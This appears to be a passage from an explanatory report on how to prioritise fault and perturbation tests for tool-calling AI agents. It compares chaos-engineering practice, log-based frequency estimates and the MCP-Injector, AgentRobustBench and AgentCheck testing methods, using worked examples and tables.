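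Software testing gave a more encouraging result. Programmers judge a set of tests by the bugs it catches, but they seldom have a list of a program's real bugs, so researchers create artificial ones, called mutants, by making tiny automatic edits such as replacing a "less than" with a "less than or equal to". *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs with 321,000 lines of code to check whether tests that catch the real bugs also catch more of the mutants.

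Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even after accounting for how much of the code each set ran. For 73% of the real bugs, a test that exposed the bug also exposed additional mutants of the commonly used kinds. Stronger or new kinds of mutant could have covered about another 10% of the bugs, but about 17% had no counterpart among mutants, often because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm.

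Two differences between the fields probably explain the opposite results. The first is whether the artificial and real problems require the same ability. A test that runs a line of code and checks the result will catch a mistake in that line, whether a program or a developer put it there. But ignoring speckles in a photograph has little to do with recognising a chair lying on its side.

The second is whether anyone had been optimizing for the score. Developers write tests to catch their own bugs, not mutants, so the number of mutants those tests catch is a fairly reliable sign of the tests' quality. Many of the image models had been trained to resist artificial distortions, and their scores on distorted pictures rose with little improvement elsewhere.

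Both differences matter for agents, and they suggest judging each perturbation separately. An injected timeout reproduces a brief network failure well because the agent needs the same skill to handle both. It reproduces a real rate limit badly because handling one requires the opposite habit. For a renamed field, the closest harder condition is a new version of a company's software, in which both names and rules change. Renaming the field tests whether the agent can handle the new names but doesn't test whether it can handle the new rules.

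Training could make even good substitutes for harder conditions less predictive. Developers can generate unlimited injected errors and renamed fields, so these are as convenient for training as for testing. If agents train on them, a higher score may reflect only that training, and any correlation with failures in harder conditions found in earlier models would have to be measured again in new ones.

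## How can testers choose perturbations by risk as well as cost?

Testers with limited time can compare perturbations by how much failure each would reveal relative to the work of testing it. Suppose a company's developers are deciding which of three conditions to test on its flight-booking agent. The figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of runs affected | Drop in success when it occurs | Expected loss over all runs | Days to build the test | Loss covered per day |
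|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | 2% | 5 points | 0.1 points | 1 | 0.10 |
| Rate limit | 10% | 15 points | 1.5 points | 5 | 0.30 |
| Stale data | 8% | 40 points | 3.2 points | 30 | 0.107 |

The expected loss is the share of runs affected multiplied by the drop in success, so rate limits lower the agent's overall success rate by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points. Together, the three conditions lower it by 4.8 points. A suite that tests only renamed fields covers about 2% of that loss.

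It is reasonable to consider how long each test takes. Stale data causes two-thirds of the loss, but a team that starts there will test nothing else for a month. The rate limit has a much higher loss per day of work than the other two. But time alone shouldn't decide the order, because the quickest test is the renamed field, which has the lowest loss per day of work.

Loss per day can also mislead, because a half-built test finds nothing. Suppose the team has 30 days. If it tests the rate limit first, the remaining 25 days are too few to test stale data. It tests the renamed field instead and covers 1.6 points in total. If it spends all 30 days on stale data, it covers 3.2 points. With 35 days, it can test both the rate limit and stale data and cover 4.7 points.

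The inputs are also uncertain. If stale data affects 7% of runs instead of 8%, its loss per day falls to 0.093, below that of renaming. Developers don't know how much a perturbation lowers the success rate until they run some version of the test. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If a failure caused by stale data costs three times as much to fix as one caused by a rate limit, weighting by that cost puts stale data just ahead of the rate limit, at 0.32 to 0.30.

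Sometimes an easy perturbation is the best choice even by this measure. Putting one outdated value into a tool's reply might take a day. If this test revealed a quarter of the failures that stale data causes, it would cover 0.8 points in that day, more than any test in the table, but leave the other 2.4 points uncovered.

### The chaos-engineering rule

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* recommends prioritising events by potential impact or estimated frequency, but doesn't specify which to use when they disagree. In the example, the rate limit is the most frequent condition and stale data has the largest impact, while renaming ranks last on both. The rule also leaves out cost.

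O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Vary Real-World Events*, from a book on chaos engineering, adds cost to the rule. It advises engineers to estimate how often an event happens and how much harm it does, then weigh both against the cost and complexity of causing it. Netflix shuts down individual machines because machines fail often and shutting one down is cheap. It also simulates the loss of an entire region of its cloud provider, although this is expensive and complicated, because a real regional outage would affect so many customers. Basiri and colleagues explain that the engineers can't switch a region off, so they redirect its traffic as if it had gone offline. They do this once a month, whereas Chaos Monkey, the tool that shuts down individual machines, runs continuously on weekdays. A team can therefore run an expensive test less often instead of dropping it.

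The O'Reilly chapter also recognises convenience as a reason to choose a fault. Hardware failure is not a common cause of downtime, but it is a good way to introduce an organisation to the method because engineers find it relatable and it is easy to simulate. This is a sensible reason to start with easy faults, but it doesn't justify testing only those.

One injected fault can also represent several causes. If a service survives failed calls to another service, it should also survive that service's bad software updates, misconfigurations and accidental shutdowns, because they all look the same to the caller. Testers of agents can similarly use one test to cover everything that makes a tool stop answering, and add up the frequencies of those causes. This only works if the agent should respond to every cause in the same way. An overloaded service doesn't belong in the total, because the agent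 should respond by slowing down.

Testers usually estimate the frequency and impact of failures from records of past ones. Basiri and colleagues suggest finding out which events contributed to earlier outages, and AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud services, recommends using post-incident analyses to estimate both. Incident records probably understate failures that produce no error message. A service outage is hard to miss, but an agent that books the wrong flight and reports success may leave no trace until the customer complains.

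Chaos engineers also prefer to experiment on live traffic, which removes the need to build a simulation. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found that fewer sources discuss this practice than discuss varying real-world events, although both are core principles of the method. Live experiments are harder to justify for agents. When Netflix makes its bookmark service fail, a film starts from the beginning instead of where the viewer stopped, but an agent that mishandles a fault may buy two tickets instead of one. The O'Reilly chapter advises engineers to cause only events that they expect the system to handle, so testers have to try the conditions they are least sure about in a simulated environment first.

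### Estimating frequency from a company's own logs

An operational profile needs the frequency of each condition, not just a list of conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) shows how much the frequencies matter, using GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. The model's expected score is 83.8% if 80% of a company's questions resemble the easier set, but 62.3% if only 20% do. The paper also warns that records of real use are incomplete, since important kinds of task may be rare, privacy rules limit what companies can use, and users give feedback selectively. The two scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which leaves deriving a profile from real usage to future research.

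*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes a way to use a small log without treating its frequencies as exact. The method is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each frequency. Applied to a condition that occurs in $m$ of $M$ logged runs, the range is

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \le f \le \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the weight the analyst gives to beliefs held before seeing the log. With 50 runs and $s = 2$, a condition that occurs in four of them gets a range of 7.7% to 11.5%. A condition that never occurs gets 0 to 3.8%, so the analyst doesn't treat it as impossible.

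This range reflects only the choice of prior belief, and ordinary sampling error is much larger. Four occurrences in 50 runs are compatible with a true frequency of about 2% to 19%. In the invented example, stale data would then have a loss per day of 0.03 to 0.26, so it could rank well below renaming or close to the rate limit. Forty occurrences in 500 runs narrow the frequency to between 6% and 11% and the loss per day to between 0.08 and 0.14, which is enough to rank stale data below the rate limit if the estimated drop in success is right.

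Frequent errors may also do little harm. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) studied agents that operate ServiceNow, a business software platform, almost entirely by sending commands to its programming interface. Errors from that interface were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, which suggests that the agents usually recovered. A developer who chose tests by counting error messages in the agents' logs would spend time on a problem that the agents could already handle.

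### MCP-Injector: frequencies from public bug reports

A team without its own logs can look at other people's failures. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used public bug reports to decide which faults to inject and how often. Their reports concern tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software. They built their fault injector, MCP-Injector, as follows:

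1. In September 2025, the team collected 1,774 active public code repositories for MCP tools.
2. They took up to 200 recent issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each repository and joined them with their comments, which gave 103,166 threads.
3. They filtered the threads by keyword and removed duplicates, non-English threads and threads about building the software, leaving 57,240.
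4. GPT-4o labelled each thread with a type of failure and its persistence. A permanent failure recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause, a transient one clears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes.
5. The team discarded 42,411 threads that described no failure and about 1,000 unclear ones. Each combination's share of the remaining 13,824 became its probability in the injector.
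6. A program between the agent and its tools draws a combination at random on the agent's first call and applies it. The draws follow from a fixed starting number, or seed, so with the same seed and the same sequence of calls the agent meets the same faults.

| What the agent sees | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 9,075 | 669 | 97 |
| Wrong but well-formed output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 |
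| No reply at all | 963 | 167 | 4 |
| Output in an invalid format | 511 | 47 | 1 |
| Output with a small mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 |
| Late reply | 157 | 51 | 1 |

Two researchers also labelled 117 of the threads by hand. Agreement was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's main text does not make clear whether these figures measure the researchers' agreement with each other or with GPT-4o.

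The team then ran 25 tasks with two open models of different sizes, three agent frameworks and three seeds. Each combination ran without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored the results out of 10. The average task-completion score was 8.08 with the injector passing everything through and 3.23 with faults. Agents still finished at least 88% of runs in every combination, so the lower score comes mainly from poor answers. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score under faults than the smaller one, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest difference.

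The fall from 8.08 to 3.23 is weak evidence that the agents lack robustness, because many of the tasks could no longer be solved. Each fault applies to all of the agent's tools, and a permanent fault affects every call. Permanent error messages and permanent silence together have a 73% probability in the injector, and in either case no tool ever returns a result. The best an agent can do is report the problem or answer from memory, and reporting the problem earned little credit. One agent told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure.

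Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that their profile reflects what people report. Permanent failures account for 91.3% of it and transient ones for 0.75%. Public issues over-represent failures that persist and are easy to reproduce, so the team presents the result as a stress profile, not as a measure of how often tools fail in use. A developer whose call works on the second attempt has little reason to report the first failure, and maintainers can't do much about a bug they can't reproduce. Each thread also counts once, whether the failure affected one user or thousands. Mined reports therefore have their own convenience bias towards failures that are easy to reproduce and describe. To support the profile's shape, the team cites an analysis of 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions, of which 61.4% were easily reproducible, about 30 points below the profile's share of permanent failures.

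The injector made the imbalance worse. Of the 1,905 faults that agents encountered, 99.5% were permanent and nine were transient or intermittent. A permanent fault occurs on every call, while an intermittent one, even after the injector has selected it, occurs with a probability of at most 10% per call. The median run made only two calls. The team had calculated these probabilities for a schedule that alternates between working and failing periods, but the released program uses them differently. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about faults that clear up, including the temporary outages and rate limits that a good agent should survive.

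### AgentRobustBench: evidence that a problem has occurred

Zhou and colleagues linked each of the 22 perturbation types in AgentRobustBench to a public issue or a published study, but did not try to count cases. They then reopened every issue to check that it described the right problem and came from software related to tool-calling agents. They replaced two issues that failed this check. One, cited for reworded tool descriptions, was mainly about a bug in a scoring program, and the other, cited for abbreviated tool names, was about a data format. By their own assessment, 18 types have direct evidence and four have evidence only from related problems.

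The audit is useful because it removes perturbations that nobody has ever encountered, but its 22 types rest on only 14 public threads and one study. Five types add a second tool with the same name as the correct one, and they are all based on the same report, in which two servers registered identical tool names and the software hung. In the test, nothing hangs and the model has to choose between the tools. Another thread describes a mistake in τ-bench, where a tool that finds one-stop flights is wrongly described as finding direct ones. This shows that descriptions can be wrong, but the example comes from a benchmark, not a deployed product.

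A perturbation can also differ from the documented problem it is based on. The report cited for failed logins describes a missing header that made requests fail without a clear message. The test instead returns a message that the credentials are invalid or expired, which is much easier for an agent to interpret. Testers can therefore document a problem and still choose the version that is easiest to reproduce.

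A single report is evidence that a problem has occurred, but testers also need to know how often it occurs when they combine scores. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded on 70.9% of the clean tasks and 50.2% of the perturbed ones, an overall loss of about 21 points. Its average loss was 5 points for typos and rewording and 33 points for misleading tool names and claims about cost or speed. A company whose users make typos but whose tools are clearly labelled should expect a loss near 5 points. The 21-point figure depends on how many perturbation types and tasks the benchmark has in each category, and those numbers were not chosen to match real use.

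### AgentCheck: measuring impact on one's own agent

Benchmarks measure the drop in success for somebody else's agent and tools. AgentCheck lets developers measure it for their own. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent completes a task with its real tools, and AgentCheck stores every reply, along with the tool, the arguments and the position of the call.
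2. The agent attempts the same task again. AgentCheck returns the stored replies, except for one that it alters. If the agent reacts by making a call that has no stored reply, the call goes to the real tool.
3. The developer adds a possible fix, such as automatic retries, and runs the task a third time with the same fault.

Both runs use the same stored replies except for the altered one, so any difference between the runs should come from that reply. When Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 tests, each gave the same pass or fail result.

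AgentCheck has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults are tool failures such as timeouts, four are bad data without an error message, and four are attacks. Mazumder and Lia tested five combinations of model and agent software. The best, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest, with Llama-3.3-70B, passed 77. All five did worst on bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent population of India, and AgentCheck replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's reply still showed the year, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current.

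The team then tried fixes on the weakest agent. With automatic retries, it passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three, but it passed three stale-data scenarios, down from four. Retries worked on the timeouts because AgentCheck alters only one reply. They would have failed if the service had stayed down. Stale data gives the agent no sign that it needs to retry.

This makes AgentCheck a good way to estimate how much a one-shot fault lowers success, but the developer still needs logs or incident records to estimate how often the fault occurs. Mazumder and Lia also caution that a confirmed fix applies only to one fault in one scenario, and that they wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves.

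### What each method costs and misses

| Method | What testers learn | Main cost | Field conditions still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking events as chaos engineers do | Which events deserve a test first | Keeping incident records, and limiting the harm from live experiments | Events that left no record, and those too harmful to cause on real customers |
| MCP-Injector | How reported failures divide among types | About $800 in model fees to label the threads, plus checking by hand | Limits that respond to the agent's calls, expiring sessions, pop-ups, other users, slow change |
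| AgentRobustBench | That each kind of problem has some documented basis | Finding and rereading at least one source per type | Real delays, expiring sessions, pop-ups, other users, slow change |
| AgentCheck | How a developer's own agent reacts to a fault | Up to three runs per fault, and a safe copy of any tool that changes records | Faults that persist or combine, other users, slow change |

The last row can require a lot of work. AgentCheck's first run makes real calls, so a booking agent would make a real booking. Mazumder and Lia recommend using read-only tools or an isolated test server. If a company doesn't have such a server, building one may take longer than everything else.

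The three test tools also share the weakness of one-shot imitations, since they mostly change what the agent reads and leave the server as it was. Besides lost replies and conflicting edits, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists two failures common in distributed systems that these tools reproduce badly. An action may succeed although an immediate check still shows the old state, or only part of a compound action may take effect, perhaps with a reply that looks like success. Testing the first requires a server that delays showing a finished booking, and testing the second requires one that holds a half-finished booking.

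### Choosing what to build next

A team could estimate from its logs and incident reports how often each condition occurs, then use one-shot imitations to roughly estimate how much the frequent ones reduce success. It could save its longer projects for conditions where the expected loss is large and the imitation calls for different behaviour from the real condition, as with rate limits. The measured drops would still be provisional. In Kwok and colleagues' DataTrace experiments, injected faults ranked the models in the same order as real faults but gave very different success rates, which is a reason to trust the order of such estimates more than their size.

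New agents have no logs, and changes to an agent can make its old logs misleading. If a developer gives a booking agent permission to issue refunds, its earlier logs contain no refund failures. Some of the testing budget is therefore worth reserving for conditions that would be very harmful, even if nobody has recorded them yet.

The order should also change when better tools become available. Proxies have already made many web faults easy to produce, and versioned environments could do the same for data that change over weeks. If a ready-made environment cut the work on stale data in the invented example from 30 days to ten, that test would cover 0.32 points per day and move ahead of the rate-limit test, even though both conditions would occur as often as before.
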